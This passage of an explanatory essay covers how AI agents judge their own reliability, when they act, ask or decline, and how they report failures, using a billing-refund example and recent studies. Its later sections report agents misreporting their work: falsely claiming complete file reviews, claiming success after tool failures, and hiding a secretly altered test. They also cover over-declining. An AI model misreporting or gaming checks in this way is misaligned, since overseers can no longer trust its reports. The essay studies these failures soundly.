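| A dollar is worth ¥170 today | ¥16,500 | ¥18,700 |
| A dollar was worth ¥140 at purchase | ¥15,400 | ¥17,600 |
| The customer returns both jackets | ¥33,000 | ¥35,200 |

The second and third rows identify the fault, because the function's refund changes with today's rate and ignores the rate at purchase.

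**Checking against an outside source.** The agent might instead believe that refunds use the exchange rate on the day of the return. Its predictions would then match the function in every row, just as a coding agent's tests often match its misreading of a specification. Suppose the company's accountants once refunded a purchase that came to $55 with tax. The rate was ¥140 to the dollar at purchase and ¥150 at return. They paid back ¥7,700, but the agent's rule gives ¥8,250. The agent has to choose an old case in which the rate had changed, because otherwise both rules give the same refund.

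**Compare answers across formats.** In separate conversations, the agent works out the refund from a customer's email and from a row of order data. It also decides whether to approve a finished refund of ¥17,600, and corrects the amount if it rejects it. The last two tasks correspond to classifying and editing in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues. Every format should lead to ¥16,500. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro measure this kind of agreement with

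consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) / number of answers

If three answers are ¥16,500 and one is ¥17,600, the score is 0.75. Knowing which format gave the odd answer is more useful. If it was the order data, the agent may be misreading one of the fields.

### What consistent answers can hide

If two answers to equivalent questions contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. The agent has proof of a defect without knowing the right answer, though it may not know which answer to correct. It also has to be sure that the questions are equivalent. A refund to a gift card, for example, may legitimately follow a different rule from other refunds.

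Agreement proves much less, because one error can produce the same wrong answer every time. The following table uses invented figures for an agent that might have a sound principle, a single wrong principle or a patchwork of rules. It assumes an agent with a single principle, sound or wrong, answers consistently 90% of the time, and an agent with a patchwork 20%. It also assumes a sound principle matches a well-chosen old refund 95% of the time, a wrong one 5% and a patchwork 50%.

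| How the agent works out refunds | Before any check | After consistent answers | After also matching an old refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sound principle | 60% | 74% | 94% |
| One wrong principle | 15% | 19% | 1% |
| A patchwork of rules | 25% | 7% | 5% |

If a system's answers are consistent, it is much less likely to be relying on a patchwork, but slightly more likely than before to be relying on a single wrong principle. Only the outside case distinguishes the sound principle from the wrong one.

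The results of Mancoridis and colleagues show that a model's consistency with itself can be a poor guide to its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself on 98% of the examples it had written but misclassified 24% of the examples that came from other people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on about 31% of its own examples, yet its error rate on other people's examples was about the same as DeepSeek-R1's. The comparison is imperfect because a model may write examples that are easy to judge, but an agent that tests itself only on cases it has made up has the same problem.

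Outside cases also have to cover the work the agent is about to do. If it matches 20 randomly chosen old refunds without an error, it can be 95% confident only that its error rate on similar refunds is below about 14%. If none of the 20 involved a gift card, they are weak evidence of how accurately it handles gift card refunds.

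## Deciding whether to act, check, ask or decline

A 14% error rate might be acceptable in an agent that suggests refunds to an accountant, but far too high in one that sends the money itself. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much good its successes do, how much harm its errors do, and what it could do instead of acting.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the billing agent can send refunds by itself. A correct refund saves the company $10 of an accountant's time, and a wrong one costs $40 to put right. If the agent declines, an accountant does the work as before, and the company neither gains nor loses. When the agent's chance of being right is p, sending the refund is worth on average

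10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

This is positive only if p is above 0.8. In general, if a right action gains G and a wrong one loses L, acting is better than declining when

p > L / (G + L)

The agent should act when it is more than 33% sure if a wrong refund would cost $5, but it would need to be 99% sure if the mistake would cost $1,000.

Now suppose that for $2 an accountant will look at a refund before it goes out, and always stops a wrong one. Checking is then worth 10p − 2. That is better than declining when p is above 0.2, and better than acting unchecked when p is below 0.95:

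| Chance of being right | Decline | Check first | Act unchecked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | −$1.00 | −$35.00 | Decline |
| 60% | $0 | $4.00 | −$10.00 | Check |
| 85% | $0 | $6.50 | $2.50 | Check |
| 97% | $0 | $7.70 | $8.50 | Act |

The upper limit on p depends only on the loss and the price of the check, because a check is worth buying when the loss it is expected to prevent, $40(1 − p), exceeds its $2 price.

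Few real checks stop every wrong action. In Tencent's study of coding agents, the agents' own tests passed on 77% of correct stages and 70% of faulty ones. A $2 check that approved correct and wrong refunds at those rates would never be the best choice, because it would beat declining only when the refund was more than 84% likely to be correct, and acting unchecked would then be better still.

An overconfident agent can steadily lose money by following a sensible rule. Suppose the agent gives each refund in a batch an 85% chance of being correct, and nobody is available to check them. It expects to earn $2.50 per refund, so it sends them. If only 60% are correct, the company loses an average of $10 per refund. This 25-percentage-point error is smaller than the one Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex. If the accountant had been available, the same agent would have checked the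 batch, and the company would have earned $4 per refund. A reliable check therefore protects against much overconfidence, but not when the agent is so confident, at 97% for example, that it skips the check.

### Answering only some of the cases

Researchers call it selective prediction when a system answers if it is confident and declines otherwise. C. K. Chow analysed it in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. He showed that the best policy is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. For the billing agent, this reject option gives the same threshold of 0.8.

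Coverage is the share of cases such a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk, but how far risk falls depends on discrimination. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 60% chance of success on each of 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance on each of 50 hard ones. If it accepts every task, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 65%. If it accepts only the easy tasks, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 40%. An agent that estimates 35% for every task can only accept all of them or none.

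Chow's rule needs probabilities that are accurate. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, manage without them by setting the threshold from past cases. The billing agent could use 99 old refunds as follows:

1. For each old refund, the agent lists the possible amounts and gives each a probability. The company notes the probability given to the amount that was actually correct.
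2. It sorts these 99 numbers from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.3.
3. For a new refund, the agent keeps every amount to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The new refund's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, so the agent's list contains the correct amount at least 90% of the time. If the list contains only one amount, the agent might pay it. If it contains both ¥16,500 (at 55%) and ¥17,600 (at 40%), the agent should ask. The 90% figure holds even if the agent's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities tend to produce longer lists and more questions.

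The 90% is an average over all refunds, not the success rate for those the agent pays without asking. It also depends on new refunds resembling old ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Suppose 95% of the old refunds were in dollars, and the list contains the right amount for 93% of dollar refunds but only 33% of foreign-currency ones. The average is 90%. If the company then expands abroad and half its refunds are in foreign currencies, the average falls to 63%, and the procedure gives no warning.

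The company could set a separate threshold for each kind of refund or keep replacing old cases with recent ones. Both remedies need past cases of the right kind, so neither helps with the first gift card refund.

### Knowing where the record ends

Suppose the agent's estimate of 97% is accurate for familiar refunds, but there is a 10% chance that a particular order falls under some rule the agent has never met, where it is right half the time. Its overall chance of being right is

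0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.92

This is below 0.95, so the agent should have an accountant check the refund. An agent that did not know the limits of its competence would have sent the refund unchecked. Altered cases and well-chosen old refunds can expose superficial understanding. They also help with this decision because they show where the agent's estimates stop being reliable.

The source of the doubt also affects what the agent should do. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical system that should say "I don't know" and refer the case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts, when information about the patient is missing, or when the question is outside its scope. Asking a question can be cheaper than a referral, but only if the person asked has the missing information. If a customer writes "please refund my order" and has two orders, the agent has an even chance of picking the right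 one. Asking might cost $2 and raise that chance to 97%, which makes the refund worth $6.50 on average, after the cost of asking, instead of −$15. Asking the customer won't help if the agent's doubt is about a tax rule.

### Whether models use their own confidence

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests this decision with a game in which a model can answer a question or hand it to a teammate. The model first sees a record of 50 earlier questions, including which ones the teammate got right. Its goal is then to get as many new questions as possible answered correctly by the team. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 70%. This is the same kind of action threshold as before, but here the team can still get a question right after the model declines it.

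Ackerman ran this Delegate Game with 17 models, using science and factual questions that they had already answered once. He compared their decisions with whether they had answered correctly before, after statistically removing the influence of visible cues such as a question's topic and length. The strongest relationship was 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The decisions matched the models' earlier token probabilities somewhat better, at up to nearly 0.5.

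The models often relied on the visible cues, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several handed over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its better member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams would have done clearly better by always letting their better member answer.

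In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could anticipate its earlier answer would avoid repeating it. Since any change of wording alters some answers, he compared the results with those from a prompt that said the earlier answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly, could not explain. Models that did well in one game often did not do well in the other, so judging one's chances of being right and anticipating one's answer may be separate skills.

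The evidence that a model's confidence influences its decisions is stronger than the evidence that it leads to good ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded how confident models were in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions much better than the questions' difficulty or subject did.

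Kumaran and colleagues also altered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They took the difference between its activations on questions where it was sure and those where it was unsure, then added or subtracted this pattern while it answered 500 other questions. The model normally abstained on 28.2% of them. Steering it towards doubt raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The experiment shows that the pattern affects the decision to abstain, but the pattern may not represent confidence alone. They had chosen the sure and unsure cases partly by how strongly the model tended towards abstaining, so they may also have changed that tendency directly.

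### Doubt that changes nothing

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would earn nothing. By the formula above, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.99 for λ = 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

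The researchers also calculated what would have happened if a program had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The scores are averages over penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied for it |
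|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Applying the threshold raised every model's score, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not used. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a program would get by never answering, so their stated confidence was also too high.

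These results can be reconciled with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a model's confidence may influence whether it abstains even if the model does not work out how much confidence the stakes require. Kumaran and colleagues' models did not have to work that out. In one experiment the researchers warned them that some questions might have no right answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and in another they stated the confidence threshold outright. The wording still mattered a great deal. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and chose the most effective. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions. A developer who knows the penalties would do better to calculate the threshold in ordinary code than to describe them in a prompt.

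A model's reported confidence may also follow from its decision to answer instead of guiding that decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how reported confidence varies with the decision to answer and with whether the answer is right. For Gemma 3 on factual questions, the decision accounted for about 35% of the variation after allowing for correctness, while correctness accounted for 0.2%. Reported confidence of this kind can predict whether the model will answer but is nearly useless for deciding whether it should. Abstentions were still somewhat informative, because in every combination of model, question set and prompt, models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong than on those they had got right.

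### Agents that ask for clarification

An agent may have low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and a single confidence score does not distinguish the two. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give separate scores at every step for their confidence in the next action and for how much the request left open. The second score ranged from 0 if the request was complete to 1 if critical details were missing, and the agent had to ask for clarification when it reached 0.5.

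To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks, one about online shopping and one about simulated household chores. An instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about such a task received the full instruction. Five models tried the tasks with this prompt and with two simpler ones. With the simplest, the agent only reported its confidence in each action. The other also kept those reports in the agent's history.

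Reporting the second number generally made the agents better at telling vague requests from complete ones. But their average success rate across these benchmarks and three unaltered ones fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% with the next and 27.0% with the fullest. Matsnev calls this capability dilution and attributes it to a limited amount of reasoning being split among too many purposes. In runs that failed only with the fullest prompt, the agents often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete, then only briefly about what to do.

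The average is weak evidence of a general effect. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.6 percentage points. One pairing of model and task, DeepSeek-V3.2 on household chores, accounts for about 1.2 of those points. On the unaltered shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 did better with the second prompt (41.8%) than with the simplest (31.9%), although the second involved more handling of uncertainty.

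The effects on individual models were much larger:

| Model and tasks | Vague requests it asked about | Share of its questions about vague requests | Success, simplest prompt | Success, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 83% | 69% | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| GLM-4.7, household chores | 61% | 74% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 11% | 27% | 24.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household chores | 93% | 59% | 54.0% | 22.9% |

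The extra prompting helped GLM-4.7 on both kinds of task, so asking does not necessarily lower success. GPT-5.1 mostly failed to ask when shopping, and asked about complete requests more often than vague ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked too often. By the published rates, it asked about nearly every vague request but also about two thirds of the complete ones.

However, needless questions do not fully explain DeepSeek's fall in success. When Matsnev raised the cut-off for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, the model asked about roughly a quarter of the complete requests, fewer than with the simplest prompt. It still succeeded on only 34.8% of tasks, compared with 54.0% with the simplest prompt. These results fit well with the idea that the extra assessment interferes with the task, at least for this model.

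### Asking and declining too often

One unnecessary question costs little. If the billing agent is 98% sure a refund is correct and has an accountant check it anyway, the company earns $7.80 on average instead of $9. The larger risk is that too many questions can make the necessary ones less useful, because an accountant who sees hundreds of correct refunds will start approving them without looking. If the accountant stops only half of the wrong refunds, a $2 check is the best choice only when the agent is between 73% and 90% sure, instead of between 20% and 95%.

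Declining too often has a more obvious drawback. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions, all of which had a right answer, and it answered 637 correctly and 363 wrongly. When they let it abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 300 correctly and 134 wrongly. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

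GPT-4o also chose poorly what to decline. Declining raised the share of its answers that were right only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On the questions the researchers used for calibration, its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If they worked as well on the test questions, GPT-4o could have answered the same number of questions and got well over 90% of them right by choosing those with the highest probabilities. The prompt had encouraged caution, but GPT-4o was also too cautious when given an explicit confidence threshold. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time even if the instructions required only 46% confidence to answer.

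Laboratory tests cannot show how often agents stop in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons on each side were:

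| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
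| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

The agent evidently stops more when the work is harder, but this does not show that it stops at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Some of the interruptions to supply missing context probably came when the agent should have asked for it.

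The stakes also vary widely in practice. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An agent that demanded 99% confidence before every action would waste a lot of effort on steps it could easily undo. To judge whether an agent asks at the right times, we would need to know what each question prevented. One way to find out would be to record what the agent would have done without an answer and how often the answer changed that.

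## Reporting failures and limits to other people

When the billing agent finishes a job without asking anyone, the company learns how it went mainly from the agent's final message. In the original case, the agent reported that the refunds were done, but they were wrong for customers who had paid in foreign currencies. An agent that falsely reports success may not have noticed the failure, may have noticed it and left it out, or may have asserted something that its own record contradicts.

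### Comparing the report with the record

To tell these reasons apart, a study has to compare the report with what the agent had seen by the time it wrote it:

| Reason | The billing agent's record | Its report |
|---|---|---|
| It did not notice | Six passing tests, all in dollars | Refunds work |
| It left the failure out | A remark that a refund in yen came out wrong | Refunds work |
| It contradicted its record | No test in yen | Refunds work, including the yen refund I tested |

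The remedies differ too, because an agent that didn't notice its failure needs a better check, while one that noticed but didn't report it needs a reason to do so. Software can catch the invented test by searching the log for it.

A contradiction is the easiest of these to establish, because researchers do not need to determine what the agent knew. It does not show that the agent was lying, since an agent can lose track of what it did a hundred steps earlier. To establish an omission, researchers need evidence that the agent had noticed the failure, such as a remark in its reasoning trace. If a failing test appears in the record and the agent never comments on it, researchers cannot tell whether it overlooked the result or ignored it. The clean reports on failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* could have any of these causes, because the failure rates came from tests that the agents never saw.

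### Claiming to have read unopened files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions where they are easy to check. They asked agents to review a collection of files and report what the review had covered. The five tasks included vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. Each collection was small enough for every model to take in at once, and the researchers didn't break any tools or put the agents under pressure. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

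A program used the tool results to determine which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the results contained even one line that appeared in no other file, including when only a subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates work) had read that line. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the lists of opened and unopened files.

Agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They admitted the gap in 19.6% of these incomplete runs, said nothing about it in 27.5%, and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues call both the silent reports and the false claims misleading. By that definition, between 59% and 96% of incomplete runs were misleading, depending on the model. The last three columns here are shares of each model's incomplete runs:

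| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Said nothing | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Opus 5 always addressed the gap or denied it, while Grok 4.6 usually didn't mention it. A check for false statements alone would pass most of Grok's reports, but readers could still believe that Grok had read everything.

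An agent whose report doesn't mention the gap in its review may not have noticed it. The transcript doesn't mark which files are unopened, so the agent has to compare the list of files with what it has read, and it may never have done so. Even a false claim of completeness could come from poor monitoring, though the evidence against it was in the agent's context.

Using subagents did not make the reports more reliable. When the researchers required six of the models to use them, the agents more often opened every file, but at least 83% of each model's reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Delegation also adds a source of error, because the main agent may repeat a subagent's false claim. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5 acknowledges this problem.

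The researchers had planted defects in the files to see what a false report might conceal. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more (76.8%), but they had warned the reader.

These figures describe long, tedious reviews, not ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. But their lenient standard makes the agents look more thorough than they were. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

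### Reporting a failure in plain view

An agent has much less excuse for missing a failure when it receives an explicit error message. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 requests, each with the record of a tool that had already failed. For example, a web page had timed out, an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The model only had to write the reply. The researchers listed in advance the evidence a model would need to claim success on each task, and people marked 3,600 replies from six models against these lists.

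A fifth of the tasks were neutral. In the rest, the user expected a particular answer, was in a hurry, demanded a choice between options or wanted the failure concealed. With an ordinary prompt, the model claimed success without evidence in 22.8% of replies and invented details in 28.3%.

Pressure seems to account for most of this. Among the three models tested first, the rate of false success averaged 28.5%, but it was 85% when the user demanded a choice and near zero in the neutral, hurried and expected-answer conditions. The five conditions were the same size, so the rate was at most 57.5% when the user wanted the failure concealed. But each condition used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. A demand to pick an option also leaves the model little room to explain that the tool failed.

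These models nearly always reported a visible failure when they weren't under pressure, whereas the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study often misled people even without it. The most likely reason is that an unopened file doesn't return an error message as a crashed tool does. Kraishan's agents had the same trouble with silent tool failures.

Zhu and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One told the model not to make unsupported claims and to disclose what had gone wrong. The other, which they call an evidence contract, required the reply to have separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. These are the rates of false success:

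| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% with the ordinary prompt to 98.8% with the contract, so refusals to help do not explain the drop in false claims of success. But every tool in the benchmark had failed, so a model could have avoided all such claims by reporting failure every time. The study therefore cannot show whether the contract makes models doubt tools that worked. The people marking the replies could also tell from the format which ones used the contract, and the study reports no independent second marking.

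A contract like this might help with a failure that the agent hasn't noticed. The billing agent would have to list six tests, all in dollars, under "evidence". An accountant reading the list could see that foreign currencies were missing, although the agent had never thought of them. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, because the failure was always visible in their tasks.

### Reports from real projects

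*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. One researcher compared 435 of the agents' reports with the preceding messages and tool results, and another verified the judgements. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

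Yang and colleagues classified 339 other claims that AI agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 3.8% misdescribed the agent's actions, for example by reporting an edit it had not made.

In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the pull request the user wanted updated. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would not hang, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Both agents had done the work they described, but it did not have the result they claimed. These cases look more like oversights than concealment, although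 the study does not sort claims by what the agent knew.

A third case shows that an agent can limit what it sees by filtering output. The agent cut a code checker's output down to the line giving the number of files examined, 236, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The line showed only that the checker had run, and the filter would have hidden any errors.

This classification covers only claims that a user noticed and an agent then conceded, so it probably underrepresents subtler ones. Even the claims it covers took users an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with.

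Software can do much of the comparison between report and record. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check each claim for the kinds of discrepancy they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. They warn that their own annotations may share errors with the detector. Such a check also can't catch a failure that left no sign in the record.

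### An agent that never declared failure

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran two agents on the same 361 computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Both agents could declare that they had failed:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.7 Plus | UI-TARS-1.5 7B |
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
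| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

Kumar and colleagues write that greater capability improved the agent's work but removed its willingness to report problems. The stronger agent's claims were true 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the weaker agent, but it reported none of its 71 failures.

Two agents can't establish such a trend. Besides ability, these two differ in developer, size, surrounding software and prompt, any of which could explain the result. The prompt is an obvious candidate, because the stronger agent was instructed to use the failure command mostly for unrecoverable errors and not to second-guess a separate component that had already judged the task possible. That component correctly refused 20 impossible tasks, which don't count as declared failures. It wrongly let through seven others, and in four of those the agent concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible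 but deferred to the component.

The count may also overstate the weaker agent's candour. The agent did not claim success in 147 runs, and exactly 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. If these are the same runs, it had run out of steps in most of its 142 declared failures. Only six of the stronger agent's failures reached the limit.

A better test would compare several models of different ability under the same prompt and tools. Smyth and colleagues came closer to this with three Claude models and three GPT models. They found no effect of capability on how often reports of incomplete reviews were misleading.

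The stronger agent's runs do contain signs that it did not report problems it had noticed. In one failed run, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and then declared success. Of its 64 false claims of success, 61 mentioned no obstacle, although it had noted difficulties, such as an approach not working, in 83% of its failed runs. But it also noted such difficulties in 45% of its successful runs, and an agent that has struggled may sincerely believe that its last attempt worked.

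The number of steps an agent has taken gives people some idea of whether to believe its claim of success, without relying on its candour. The stronger agent was right 88% of the time when it claimed success within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Anthropic wants Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes being open about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions and any mistakes it made. Claude should also know the limits of its expertise and handle them responsibly.

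When Claude makes a mistake, Anthropic wants it to take responsibility, care about the consequences and learn from the mistake, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This also makes practical sense, because self-reproach doesn't help anyone work out what to fix.

The constitution also warns against hedging everything. Anthropic worries that training a model in a narrow habit can change its behaviour more widely. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. By the same reasoning, training a model to attach disclaimers to every report could teach it to protect itself instead of informing the reader.

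OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a guide to how the company wants its models to behave, including on honesty and factual accuracy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi) lists headings from an earlier version, which tell models not to lie, to state their assumptions and to express uncertainty. The first version, from 2024, ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking gives a model that is likely to be wrong a reason to hedge or decline, a reason that a test scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't provide. The 2024 version also advised models that one apology in a conversation is enough.

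These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. Anthropic acknowledges that this is true of Claude and promises to disclose such differences. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 was the least misleading of the twelve models, but it still claimed to have done a complete review in 59% of the runs where it had not.

### Rewarding a separate confession

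Training may work against these norms. If the grader sees only a summary, an agent that admits to an incomplete review can score lower than one that convincingly claims to have finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of their results but did not test it. They report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Its GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

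In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described another approach, called confessions. After the model gives its ordinary answer, it is asked to report separately whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. During training, a judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point by secretly altering a test so that its program passes. If a single grader scored the work and the confession together, the agent would probably lose that point by admitting the alteration. With separate rewards, it keeps the point whatever it confesses and earns another for confessing honestly, so it has no reason to hide the alteration. However, the confession's reward does not discourage it from altering the test. The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge, but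 a judge that could not detect a false confession would reward one too.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations that differed from its training. The tests covered inventing facts, ignoring instructions, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, and covertly pursuing other goals. The model often confessed to behaviour that its answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average across the tests, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

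A confession can't reveal an error that the model hasn't noticed. The billing agent could honestly confess that it had followed every instruction and that all six tests had passed, because a reward for honesty doesn't teach it which exchange rate the company's books require. If its confession identified the incorrect refunds after its report had mentioned no problems, that would suggest it had noticed them earlier and left them out. But the request for a confession may instead have prompted it to check again and find the error only then.
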